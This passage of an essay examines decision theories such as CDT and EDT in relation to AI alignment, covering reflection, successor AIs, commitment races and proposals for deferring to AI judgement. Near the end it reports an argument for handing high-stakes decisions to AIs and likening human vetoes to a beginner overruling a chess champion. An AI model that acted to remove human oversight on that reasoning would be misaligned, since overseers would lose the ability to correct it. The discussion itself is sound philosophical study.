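Even an overseer who follows CDT believes that the agent has probably won the million once it has taken one box. If her scores for the agent's acts reflect that belief, the agent will take one box, which she thinks is irrational. To get it to take both boxes, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates.

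If people want an AI to follow the decision procedure they would endorse on reflection, its overseer should score its acts before she sees the results. If people instead scored the AI by its profits or by whether its plans worked, its own decision theory would determine its choices, regardless of what they would have endorsed. According to Oesterheld, Christiano considers scoring before the results essential to his idea, although it makes the scores less accurate and may slow the AI's learning.

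Hindsight causes the same problem. If an idealised Hugh knew what was in the opaque box, he would rate taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, even if he followed EDT, and Arthur's decision theory would again determine the choice. Giving the reflecting person more information can therefore stop their own decision theory from determining the choice. Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions and set aside the logical link between copies of the same program, though he expects the results to carry over to that case.

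It also matters whether we ask people about acts or about theories. Oesterheld notes that CDT and EDT both recommend replacing themselves with slightly different theories, so someone convinced of one might not want an AI to use it. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a woman whose reflection leads her to CDT would want the AI to use a theory that takes one box. But if we ask her to rate the AI's options after the prediction, she rates taking both boxes higher. An AI that follows her choice of theory, as in Bostrom's version of the indirect approach, will probably win the million, while one that follows her ratings of acts, as in Christiano's, will probably win $1,000.

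### What reflection could put right

People make mistakes that they would correct if they noticed them. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a traveller whose preferences among New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles are circular, so she keeps paying to swap tickets. She would presumably stop if she noticed this, but an AI that copied her procedure would keep paying.

Reflection could also find mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Anyone who permanently fixed a decision theory in 1959 would have done so without knowing about Newcomb's problem, which Newcomb devised a year later. Yudkowsky complains that people who draw up permanent principles for AI rarely ask what happens if the principles are wrong. The possibility of finding such mistakes is the best argument for the reflective standard, but the argument assumes that reflection removes more mistakes than it introduces.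 The experiments support that assumption fairly well for circular preferences like the traveller's, but much less well for independence.

The reflective standard also works better in new situations. Someone who wants to follow existing practice has to extend it to cover exact copies or the division of a galaxy, and people will disagree about how to do that. But a person who is reflecting can consider the new case itself.

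Another argument is that the standard gets its authority from the people it applies to. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of a powerful AI deserve no more say than anyone else, and CEV lets them leave the question to humanity. People who disagree about the answer might still accept this. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares them to two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise, but they could agree to let the AI work it out from the evidence. Similarly, a delegate who is sure that CDT is correct and one who is sure it isn't could both vote for whatever people would conclude on reflection, since each expects that conclusion to match their own view.

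The comparison is a little too favourable, because physicists share a method for measuring electrons, while people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may not share a method for settling it. The agreement might also collapse if one delegate came to think that reflection would favour the other side. And the fact that someone would endorse a choice doesn't mean she has agreed to it. Yudkowsky accepts this between human beings, and says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks a powerful AI is different, because granting Fred's literal wish could kill him. That is a good reason for an AI to protect Fred from disaster, but a weaker reason to overrule him about how much risk to take.

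### Which kind of reflection?

Carlsmith mainly argues against the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, but his objections also apply to ways of deciding. If a machine's goal were stored in one part of its program, we could make the machine cleverer and check that the goal stayed the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no separately stored goal like this. Their beliefs, wishes and habits of thought are tangled together, so when reflection changes how someone decides, we may be unable to tell whether it has improved her procedure or replaced it with another.

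He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. If her idealised reflection includes reading the novel, she ends up an egoist who is glad she read it; otherwise, she remains an altruist who is glad she avoided it. A persuasive book about UDT could similarly change whether she would pay the counterfactual mugger.

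Someone has to decide whether she reads the book. We could require her to take in all the relevant information, whether or not she wants to. But if people can know the facts of Newcomb's problem without knowing which of those facts should matter, they may still not know after learning every other fact. Her conclusions might also depend on the order in which she learned things.

We could instead use the kind of reflection she favours now. But she may be torn about that too, and her present view could be mistaken. If someone wanted to fix her opinions early and never reconsider them, this approach would follow that wish.

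The remaining option is to use the kind of reflection she would favour after reflecting. This is circular and rules out very little. If she were brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, she would approve of the brainwashing because it gave her that goal. The test is slightly stricter for decision theories, because a follower of CDT would not choose to keep following it unchanged.

Carlsmith suggests two replies, and doesn't fully rely on either. Different kinds of reflection may lead to much the same place, or we might be able to live with some vagueness, as we do with the word "bald". None of his plausible idealised selves would devote everything to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by any reasonable version of the standard. Similarly, after almost any kind of reflection, people would reject paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, or choosing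 a stochastically dominated option. But the choices that fix the future may depend on the disputed questions, such as how much to stake on a long shot.

The best reply is to claim less for idealisation. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agrees that idealisation fails as a definition of what is good but thinks it is a useful heuristic, especially when we are too busy avoiding catastrophe to work out what is good directly. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* likewise treats CEV as a way to get reliable advice about what to do rather than a theory of what goodness is. Advice only has to be better than what we would otherwise have relied on. This reply defends reflection as a decision procedure but gives it up as a criterion of rightness, because advice can be wrong.

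### Minds we might not recognise

A person who took in all the relevant information would no longer be much like a person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines that are probably not conscious, and the best it can do to explain the appeal is mention happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and this version of him says that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether it sees something precious he is missing or has gone wrong, and he isn't sure there is an answer.

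Decision theory might produce cases like this sooner than most subjects, since some people already argue for sharing our resources with civilisations we will never meet. After a million years of thought, an idealised government might give away most of the galaxy for reasons that nobody alive could follow. We would have no way to check whether it had found a good argument or made a mistake early on.

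Yudkowsky suggested that as our extrapolated selves become harder to understand, an AI should give more weight to their warnings than to their instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can grasp. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. By the same rule, an AI could block a permanent division of the galaxy that these selves would reject, without imposing the division they prefer. Yudkowsky was not fully satisfied with the rule, and in the same essay he worried that requirements of this kind would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt.

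Christiano's remedy is to reflect for less time, because he expects that very long thought could lead someone to care less about the real world or convince her that she is living in a simulation. Her conclusions after a few hours at her desk would be easier to predict and less likely to be strange. Each overseer could then approve a slightly wiser successor, with help from the AIs built so far. Carlsmith finds this gradual improvement reasonable. He also says he trusts an imagined ghost of himself, with unlimited time to look around but not much extra intelligence, partly because it is so ordinary.

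But a few hours of reflection probably wouldn't change most people's opinion on Newcomb's problem, so at first the AI would follow something close to their actual procedure. Christiano grants that gradual improvement helps most with the obvious and urgent problems, and that hard questions about which kind of reflection is best return once those are fixed. Even the early steps involve value judgements, since they can change which of a person's conflicting wishes takes priority.

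### When people still disagree

An AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's account, nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so an AI that follows CEV should prevent that, but people differ about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Yudkowsky suggests that the strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

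An AI can let everyone choose their own pizza topping, but it is harder to leave the choice of decision theory to each person. If the AI faces Newcomb's problem on behalf of humanity, it has to take one box or two. It can sometimes look for an option that is acceptable under every theory people would endorse, but Newcomb's problem has no such option, because declining both boxes is worse than taking both under either CDT or EDT.

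If people try to settle the matter by bargaining, the result depends on what happens when they fail to agree. Bostrom once suggested a kind of parliament for combining ethical theories, in which the fallback is to give complete control to one participant picked at random. Suppose 1% of participants sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others value heaven at 1 and that hell at −100. For the others, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is worse than a future with no value, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky credits the objection to Thomas Cederborg, and in 2023 he accepted it as sufficient reason to reject that fallback.

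Even if every kind of reflection led to the same conclusion, that might not settle what we should do. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow such a self. People could also refuse a decision theory they would endorse on reflection, but if they do so whenever they dislike the conclusion, reflection will never correct their views.

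### Reflection needs a decision procedure too

Someone who reflects has to choose which arguments to read, which steps to check and when to stop. These are decisions under uncertainty, so she needs a decision procedure before she has found the one she will endorse. A fanatic still hoping to find infinite value might never stop reflecting. A very cautious person might refuse to read anything that could change her mind for the worse.

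The procedure people start with could therefore determine where they finish. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results or to nearly the same one. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because for any process of reflection Carlsmith considers, he can imagine another that checks it for mistakes, and another to check that one, and he sees no natural place to stop.

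Yudkowsky replies that the starting point only has to be good enough to recognise an improvement, and that people can work on it for years before an AI relies on it. This is plausible for decision theory, because the main theories agree on most of the choices that come up in an inquiry. Deciding whether to reread a proof or show it to a critic is rarely a Newcomb-like problem. Followers of CDT and EDT could run the same investigation without either tilting it towards their own view through their choice of what to read.

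More ambitious schemes are more vulnerable. Some people imagine idealised reflection as many copies of one person who argue, vote and trade with one another. If 1,000 copies each care only about their own comfort, the dull work of checking arguments poses the same problem as the ten settlements' asteroid defence. Nobody does it under CDT, while everyone may do it under EDT. The quality of the reflection would then depend on the decision theory that the reflection was supposed to judge. Giving the copies a common goal would remove this problem. Using a dozen dissimilar people would too, but they would miss mistakes that a thousand diligent copies might find.

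## Can the decision theory be left for later?

If how well reflection goes depends on the decision theory of whoever is reflecting, people who build a powerful AI may have to give it a decision theory long before they know which is right. The alternative is to let the AI work it out, which Christiano thinks may well be possible. In his post on Arbital, he argues that an AI should be able to do any work on these questions at least as well as he could. He thinks the best reason to study decision theory now is his worry about how an AI's many parts would work together, but that even this reason is weaker than people often assume.

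In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) warn against handing over a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for faster ways to approximate it, but someone living before the theory existed could only have asked for a good way to revise her beliefs, and might not have been able to judge the answer. Soares and Fallenstein think some problems can wait, such as computer vision, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to see better and will improve its own vision. Whether this one can wait too depends largely on whether an AI would likewise correct a poor decision theory.

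Rob Bensinger gives a different reason for MIRI's work on the subject, which is that engineers who don't understand good reasoning will struggle to predict which AI designs are safe or to find the cause when one goes wrong. Puzzles about copies and predictors suggest that people don't yet have that understanding. He says MIRI doesn't aim to install a theory in an AI, and that it would be fine if good reasoning arose in one without anybody planning it. Evolution produced people who can reason about probabilities without any theory of probability, but it took a great deal of trial and error. The weakness of this argument is that the understanding may come too late. Engineers built today's most capable AI systems without settling any of these puzzles, and the record on Newcomb's problem gives little reason to expect a solution soon.

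People disagree partly because "leaving it to the AI" can mean two things. An AI that tries to improve its own decision theory will judge each change by the theory it already has. An AI that tries to find out what people would conclude, as Christiano proposes, has to judge by those people's standards. The best-developed argument against delegation applies to the first kind of AI.

### An AI designs its successor

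Suppose an AI that follows CDT finishes writing a successor on 1 January and hands control to it. The successor will face Newcomb's problem many times, against predictors that are never wrong. Some will scan the successor after 1 January. Others scanned the original AI in December and worked out what any successor it built would do.

With the later scans, the design of the successor affects the prediction. A successor that takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so the successor receives $1,000,000, while one that takes both boxes receives $1,000. CDT therefore recommends building a successor that takes one box in these cases.

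If the predictor used the December scans, nothing the AI does now can affect what is in the boxes. CDT therefore recommends building a successor that takes both, just as it recommends taking both in the ordinary problem. The predictor foresaw this in December and left the opaque box empty.

| Predictor's scan | Boxes the successor takes | Successor receives | An AI that always takes one box would receive |
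|---|---|---|---|
| Of the successor, after 1 January | One | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Of the original AI, in December | Both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this design and adds that any further AIs the successor builds will treat the same date as special. If half the predictors this line of AIs meets rely on December scans, it will average $500,500 a game instead of $1,000,000.

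In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) find the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the AI can rewrite itself before someone copies it, CDT recommends becoming an AI that cooperates, since the copy will inherit the change. If its first chance comes after the copying, CDT recommends against rewriting, because the change would no longer affect the copy. The AI has the same goals in both cases but counts different things as depending on its choice, and getting better at pursuing its goals gives it no reason to correct that. Soares and Fallenstein think EDT has a similar problem.

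In one of their examples, a rogue researcher can predict an AI perfectly from its original code. The researcher has a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can change itself so that it would refuse to pay. If the AI would make this change, the researcher can tell from the original code and will never release the virus. But an AI that follows CDT treats the researcher's forecast as fixed. If it is sure the virus is coming, it expects the change to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to prevent the change.

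An AI with poor eyesight can tell that it would do better with sharper vision, but an AI that follows CDT corrects its decision theory only for the part of the problem that lies in its future.

### How much would this cost?

A defender of CDT would deny that the successor is flawed, since the December money was already gone. But someone who thinks the AI should have taken one box needs to know how often the difference would matter.

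Old scans might be fairly common, since developers keep saved versions of their models and someone could steal one. Yudkowsky argues that rivals could use such knowledge to take nearly everything in a negotiation. Suppose two AIs can split $10. The first offers the second a share, and if the second refuses, both get nothing. If the second predictably refuses anything below $9.99, a first AI that follows CDT will offer $9.99 and keep a cent. It won't expect a tougher successor to do better, because it also regards the rival's policy towards its successors as fixed.

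There are good replies to this. An AI powerful enough to settle the long-term future might have to stop dangerous rivals from appearing anyway, in which case nobody nearby could exploit it. The successor might also be able to hide its origins, so that a rival would have to judge it by its present code. Yudkowsky himself thinks a first AI could probably get by with CDT if it did a limited job, thought about a limited range of things and couldn't freely rewrite itself, but that CDT is unsuitable for anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition.

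These replies don't help with civilisations that no signal can reach. EDT can recommend giving them a large share of our resources, 20% in one of the earlier examples, but an AI descended from a follower of CDT would not give them any in the hope of a return, however long it spent improving itself. This refusal could be the greatest loss from starting with the wrong theory if the case for sharing is sound, but it would save us from a large mistake if the case is unsound.

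Builders could avoid the problem by having the AI defer to people about how to decide, as an approval-directed agent would. This is the strongest point in Christiano's favour. But the AI would then have to predict the results of human philosophy, or do the philosophy itself, and it isn't clear that it would do either well.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he was sceptical of any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer themselves. He thought such questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, so more computing power doesn't help by itself. Wei Dai has argued for the opposite approach, in which an AI ideally solves decision theory by doing good philosophy. He still considers bad philosophy a serious risk, though he worries more about subtler errors than about an AI settling on causal decision theory. In *Can AI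 do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog says it is reasonably likely that AIs can learn to do philosophy well, but grants that the main obstacle is people's general inability to verify the answers.

### Mistakes that no test can reveal

DiGiovanni (2025) makes this obstacle more precise in *Clarifying 'wisdom'*. He imagines two copies of an AI that is aligned with human wishes and excels at everything people can test objectively. They have made the world safe and are wondering whether to trade with distant civilisations. They agree to do whatever is best according to the most reasonable decision theory and beliefs, then find they don't know what "most reasonable" means. They consider asking copies of themselves to reflect on it, but they are already the copies that people asked to reflect. They then consider idealising their developers' views, but get stuck on what "idealise" means.

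DiGiovanni argues that some views help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, yet nobody can check objectively whether they are right. He calls the subjects of these views "wisdom concepts", which include decision theory and the standards for rational belief and for good philosophy itself. An AI can show that its forecasting methods work by making accurate forecasts, but this doesn't settle which methods to trust on questions where the outcome will never be observed.

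Suppose two AIs have equally good records at forecasting elections, designing drugs and running companies. One follows CDT and the other follows EDT, but neither has met a predictor or a copy of itself, so their records don't reveal the difference. Someone then asks each whether to promise a fifth of the galaxy's resources to the goals of distant civilisations. The CDT AI thinks promising would be a catastrophic waste and the EDT AI thinks refusing would be, so telling both to avoid catastrophic mistakes won't make them agree.

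DiGiovanni concludes that people can't leave all thinking about these subjects to future AIs. The first AIs they defer to need acceptable starting attitudes, because those attitudes will shape the AIs that come later. We can't rely on alignment to ensure this. An AI that fully shared our aims would also share our attitudes to philosophy, but we can't directly observe whether an AI is aligned. We can observe that it hasn't tried to take over and that it does well on tests, but neither is much evidence of how it will handle questions with no checkable answers.

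The argument doesn't require anyone to find the correct decision theory first. Acceptable starting attitudes might amount to little more than taking objections seriously and not treating the first tidy theory as final. DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this work to do in advance. He also considers leaving the questions to a large population of copied human minds, but notes that it would still matter which humans were copied, and that competition could select philosophical views for reasons other than merit.

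### Commitments that can be revised

An AI might do the most harm by committing itself before it has thought of something important. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that was best before it made its observations, is especially vulnerable because its original view might have left out whole possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a remedy and illustrate it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other.

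Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She believes the other driver can predict her perfectly and wants to avoid a crash, so she adopts a policy of never swerving. The other driver keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores the new idea and sticks to her policy. If she is *open-minded*, she asks which policy she should have adopted at the start if she had thought of such drivers. Let c be the probability she should have given to meeting one. Never swerving was worth −10 × c, because she crashes into these drivers and the others get out of her way. Swerving when the other driver keeps coming was worth −1, because the ordinary driver predicts it and keeps coming too. She should therefore swerve if c is above 10%. If she settles on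 50%, swerving was worth −1 and never swerving was worth −5.

This makes her easier to exploit. An ordinary driver who foresees her reasoning can keep going so that she thinks of the other kind of driver and swerves. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being stubborn. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always follow the policy that is best on an agent's revised view and also avoid this sort of exploitation. They would accept some exploitation, which seems right if the alternative is keeping a promise that rested on an obvious oversight.

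DiGiovanni describes a stronger version, "really open-minded updatelessness". The original version lets an agent revise its plans when it discovers new possibilities or changes its principles for assigning initial probabilities. The stronger one also allows any other revision that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse. This matters because a commitment to be wise can contain an assumption that nobody noticed. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted at the start, where "wiser" means having the AI's latest list of possibilities, principles for setting initial probabilities and view of what exists. Later, it rejects Bayesianism, the view that rational belief works by starting with initial probabilities and updating them. Its commitment still requires it to ask which initial probabilities it should have had, so it has accidentally locked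 itself into Bayesianism.

Nobody has specified the stronger version well. A wiser self that can revise anything might drop the commitment, so a rival has no reason to trust that commitment. Defining the wiser self more narrowly risks another accident like the one with Bayesianism. The builders would also have to say which changes count as wisdom, and the reflective standard faces the same difficulty with people.

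### Two demands for 60%

An AI may not have time to become wiser before it commits itself. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first will win if the other driver is sensible, so each has a reason to do it early. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a similar case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of it. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may build one before either finds out. The successors' demands then add up to 120%, and neither can back down.

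Each could instead promise to demand 60% only if the other hasn't made an incompatible commitment. But if one AI sees the other make this promise, it can commit to a high demand and wait for the other to withdraw, so both may prefer to commit unconditionally.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AIs to be able to use *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The idea is to make conflict less harmful while the parties bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. For example, each AI could commit to a renegotiation rule. It would make its usual demand but, if conflict followed, propose a less destructive outcome and accept it if the other AI proposed the same one.

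Suppose the resource is 100 star systems and a war would destroy them all. If both sides make fixed demands for 60, both get nothing. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out a version of renegotiation in which neither side does worse than if it had given in completely to the other. Each therefore gets at least 40, although the remaining 20 might go to waste. The AIs don't have to agree on a fair division, which is a big advantage because even very capable AIs might disagree about fairness.

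Another version uses a *surrogate goal*. One AI comes to care about something harmless, such as keeping a particular moon free of craters, exactly as much as it cares about its cities. A rival can then get the same concessions by threatening the moon. If the threat fails and the rival carries it out, the damage is to the moon rather than a city.

The proposal has difficulties. AIs that expect to lose little from conflict may demand more, much as insured drivers may take less care, so each will want assurance that the other's demands haven't risen. The AIs also have to agree on the same fallback. The known results depend on assumptions about what the AIs believe and whether each can verify what the other would have done otherwise. Surrogate goals arguably work only if the AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

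The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such arrangements by default, and worries mainly that someone will rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone, but every exception to such a rule gives a misaligned AI something to exploit.

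Safe Pareto improvements would limit the damage from early commitments without requiring anyone to settle on a decision theory first. The choice of theory still matters, because an AI's decision theory may affect whether it has a reason to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to leave that question to AI research assistants later, but it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

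### What to do in the meantime

Institutions need a procedure to use until someone has a better answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI's imperfect alignment is good enough to justify letting it decide. A made-up example shows how much this depends on whether people can undo the AI's mistakes. Suppose a good choice is worth 100 and a bad one 0, and an official chooses well 60% of the time. An AI has an 80% chance of sharing people's values, in which case it chooses well 95% of the time. Otherwise it always chooses badly. Overall, the AI chooses well 76% of the time, so its choices are worth 76 on average, compared with 60 for the official's. But if a misaligned AI's choice also does lasting damage of D, the AI's average falls to 76 − 0.2 × D, and the official is the better choice once D is above 80.

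*Keeping humans in charge* is the obvious response when the damage could be permanent. People can consult AIs, ignore advice they distrust and change their minds. An AI's untested philosophical attitudes then affect the outcome only through what it persuades people to do. The main objection is that people will often have to decide on proposals they can't understand. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator based on physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. They could at least try the accelerator, but if the AI gave an equally inscrutable argument about how to divide the galaxy, they couldn't approve it as an experiment.

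*Restricting AIs to reversible choices* would provide much of the benefit of their abilities while leaving the largest questions undecided. An AI could run a power grid or test a small colony, but couldn't decide who gets the galaxy or permanently bind its successors. Delay does little harm when the resources will last for billions of years, so this restriction seems the best default for dividing space if nobody else is about to take it.

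Waiting isn't always reversible. While a government waits, a rival may commit first or settle the places that the government left empty. Even thinking may permanently change an AI's position. Wei Dai worries that an AI could weaken its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long, because the other agent then has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal that favours itself. Whether this danger is real depends partly on decision theory, so an AI may need some view of the subject just to know which of its choices are reversible.

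*Handing decisions to reflective AIs* is the most ambitious arrangement. Bentham's Bulldog expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people and to decide faster, and he compares a human veto over them to letting a beginner veto a chess champion's moves. He also expects human values to drift a long way whatever we do, so keeping people in charge wouldn't preserve the values we have now. People could keep the solar system and let the AIs decide about more distant space. If the AIs concluded that there are no moral facts, they would look for a compromise among the views that people would reach on reflection.

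The proposal includes several safeguards. Before the handover, AIs would make low-stakes decisions and then advise people on high-stakes ones. Governments could require leading models from different companies to agree on a plan, so that no company could use its own model to seize power. If the handover came early, a legal process similar to a constitutional convention would let people take control back. In an interview with Forethought, the author also discussed whether a handover should be reversible and what form it might take, from elected AI representatives to political rights for digital minds.

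The main objection is that people would have to recognise good philosophy in an AI before handing power to it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could probably judge whether it argues clearly and notices mistakes, but philosophers who do both already disagree about Newcomb's problem. Agreement between several companies' models would be reassuring if they had reached it independently, but less so if they had all learned from much the same books and websites. A right to take power back helps only while the AIs honour it and people can tell that something has gone wrong.

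An AI may also reflect on its values without reflecting on how it makes decisions. It could revise its moral views with an open mind for a million years while every successor it built followed the same rule about predictions made before 1 January. Anyone testing whether an AI is ready for a handover would therefore need to check whether it can reconsider its decision theory by some standard other than the theory itself.

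## Is there a correct decision theory, and what should the unsure do?

An AI can reconsider its decision theory only if it has some standard for comparing theories, and people don't agree on one. There might be a fact about which theory is correct. The best theory might instead be the one whose followers are most successful. Or perhaps people can only ask which theory fits the judgements they still hold after careful thought.

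### Facts about what is rational

*Realism and Rationality* (Garfinkel 2019) defines *realism* as the view that there are facts about what people should do or believe, and *anti-realism* as the view that there are none. Surveys suggest that realists outnumber anti-realists among philosophers by about two to one.

One reason to be a realist is that people who agree on all the other facts can still disagree about what to do. In Garfinkel's example, a dying man can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive, so one theorist tells him to accept. Another, who thinks risk aversion is rational, tells him to refuse. If "he should accept" meant "accepting maximises expected value", the second theorist would be denying something obvious. She seems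 instead to be disagreeing about something that the probabilities and payoffs don't settle.

But it is hard to see how anyone could learn such facts. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection didn't favour people for having accurate intuitions about what they should do, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those intuitions were accurate. Garfinkel knows of no good answer to this argument. Reflection may not help much, because it works largely by testing intuitions against one another.

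If there is a fact about which theory is correct, people's habits and reflective conclusions don't determine it, but both can be evidence about it. Reflection is probably good evidence about clear mistakes, such as circular preferences. It is weak evidence about Newcomb's problem, because specialists mostly favour taking both boxes while LessWrong readers overwhelmingly favour taking only one, so most of one group must be wrong. Someone who believes there is such a fact might therefore want an AI to treat people's reflective conclusions as a clue to the right theory, but would have to accept that the AI might adopt a theory those people would never endorse.

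If there is no such fact, no decision theory is correct. Garfinkel is puzzled by people who reject realism but still argue about which theory is correct, and compares them to an atheist who follows debates about which god is the true one. One reader replied that a physicist can say two things happened at the same time without believing in absolute simultaneity. Similarly, "you should take one box" could be shorthand for a claim about the results, combined with an expression of approval.

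For an anti-realist, what people would endorse on reflection may be the only guide to choosing a decision theory. But anti-realism doesn't imply that anyone *should* follow what they would endorse. Garfinkel points out that "there are no facts about what we should do, so we should do what we want" is no better an argument than one that ends "so we should open souvenir shops". If anti-realism is true, someone who keeps her present habits and refuses to reflect on them is making no mistake about rationality. She may still prefer to reflect, for example because she doesn't want to act on a confusion.

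### Testing theories by their results

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Greene proposes testing decision theories much as a pharmacist tests drugs. We decide what counts as a good outcome, imagine giving different theories to otherwise similar agents, and work out how well the agents do on average. Greene's dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), defends the idea as a way to make rationality objective, since it lets us predict that rational agents will tend to do better than irrational ones with equally accurate beliefs.

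Part of the inspiration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Under standard game theory, they should choose at random, which wins half the time. But most people say "heads". If 85% do, two strangers match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. Schelling thought that whichever rule did best in such a game was rational, however people justified it. People's actual procedure does better here than the theory's, so judging procedures by their success doesn't automatically favour the more sophisticated one.

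To make the test fair, Greene assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to think, so that their limitations don't count against the theory they use. Rewards must also depend on what agents do or would do, regardless of which theory leads them to do it. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug wouldn't count against the drug.

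Even with these controls, the result in Newcomb's problem depends on what we vary. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed and vary the act, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If we instead vary the agent's theory before the prediction, the predictor responds to the change, and agents whose theory recommends one box end up far richer on average. Greene argues for varying the theory on the grounds that it is odd to regard an agent's rationality as a hindrance to getting what she wants. Varying the theory doesn't favour refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion case, because changing someone's decision theory doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

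But the test doesn't work if the prediction comes before the agent exists, because no theory she adopts can then affect the boxes. Greene thinks we would learn from an experiment on such a case only about whatever produced the agent, and nothing about her rationality. This limit is a problem for AI systems, since a predictor might study a system's developers before they build it.

Nor has anyone found a fully satisfactory theory of this type. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory, agents keep their earlier resolutions, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when it makes its offer. Under Christopher Meacham's, they follow the plan they would have chosen from their initial beliefs, before any evidence. If they compare plans by what they cause, they should take one box only if they would initially have given a probability above about 0.1% to living before the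 prediction. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence would have any definite probability for this. He also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

### Which comparison is fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair dilemma, meaning every dilemma whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why defenders of the rival theories need not accept this. If evidential dependence is what matters, EDT often does better than FDT. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control.

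Garfinkel illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which two copies both cooperate and get 1 each. If only one of them had been born a defector, she would have got 2, so defecting looks better. If both had been born defectors, each would have got 0, so cooperating looks better. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about which one to use.

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "this theory is better" might mean. In Newcomb's problem, if we imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, the prediction no longer has to match her act, and taking both boxes wins. Taking one box wins if we instead compare the agents who actually take one box with those who take both. The post concludes that people have nothing left to argue about once they say exactly which comparison they mean, and that choosing a decision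 theory is more like choosing a programming language than discovering the structure of benzene.

One reader objected that people could have said the same about theories of matter before modern chemistry, when alchemists and metalworkers each had concepts that suited their work. Decision theory has also made discoveries that the whole field uses, such as probability theory, so more may follow. Another reader answered that the comparison fits research on how to build useful agents, but not arguments about whether rationality requires us to cooperate with distant civilisations.

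A practical purpose narrows the options. Someone building an AI wants to know what will happen if she gives it one theory or another. But this "if" also means different things under CDT and EDT, because her choice of design may be evidence about things it doesn't cause.

### A criterion that recommends another procedure

Garfinkel and MIRI's Rob Bensinger debated these questions in 2019 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Garfinkel argued that philosophers and AI researchers often talk past each other because "CDT" can refer to a criterion or a procedure. Someone can accept CDT as a criterion but reject it as a procedure, just as a utilitarian might think that right acts maximise happiness but that constantly calculating happiness produces less of it.

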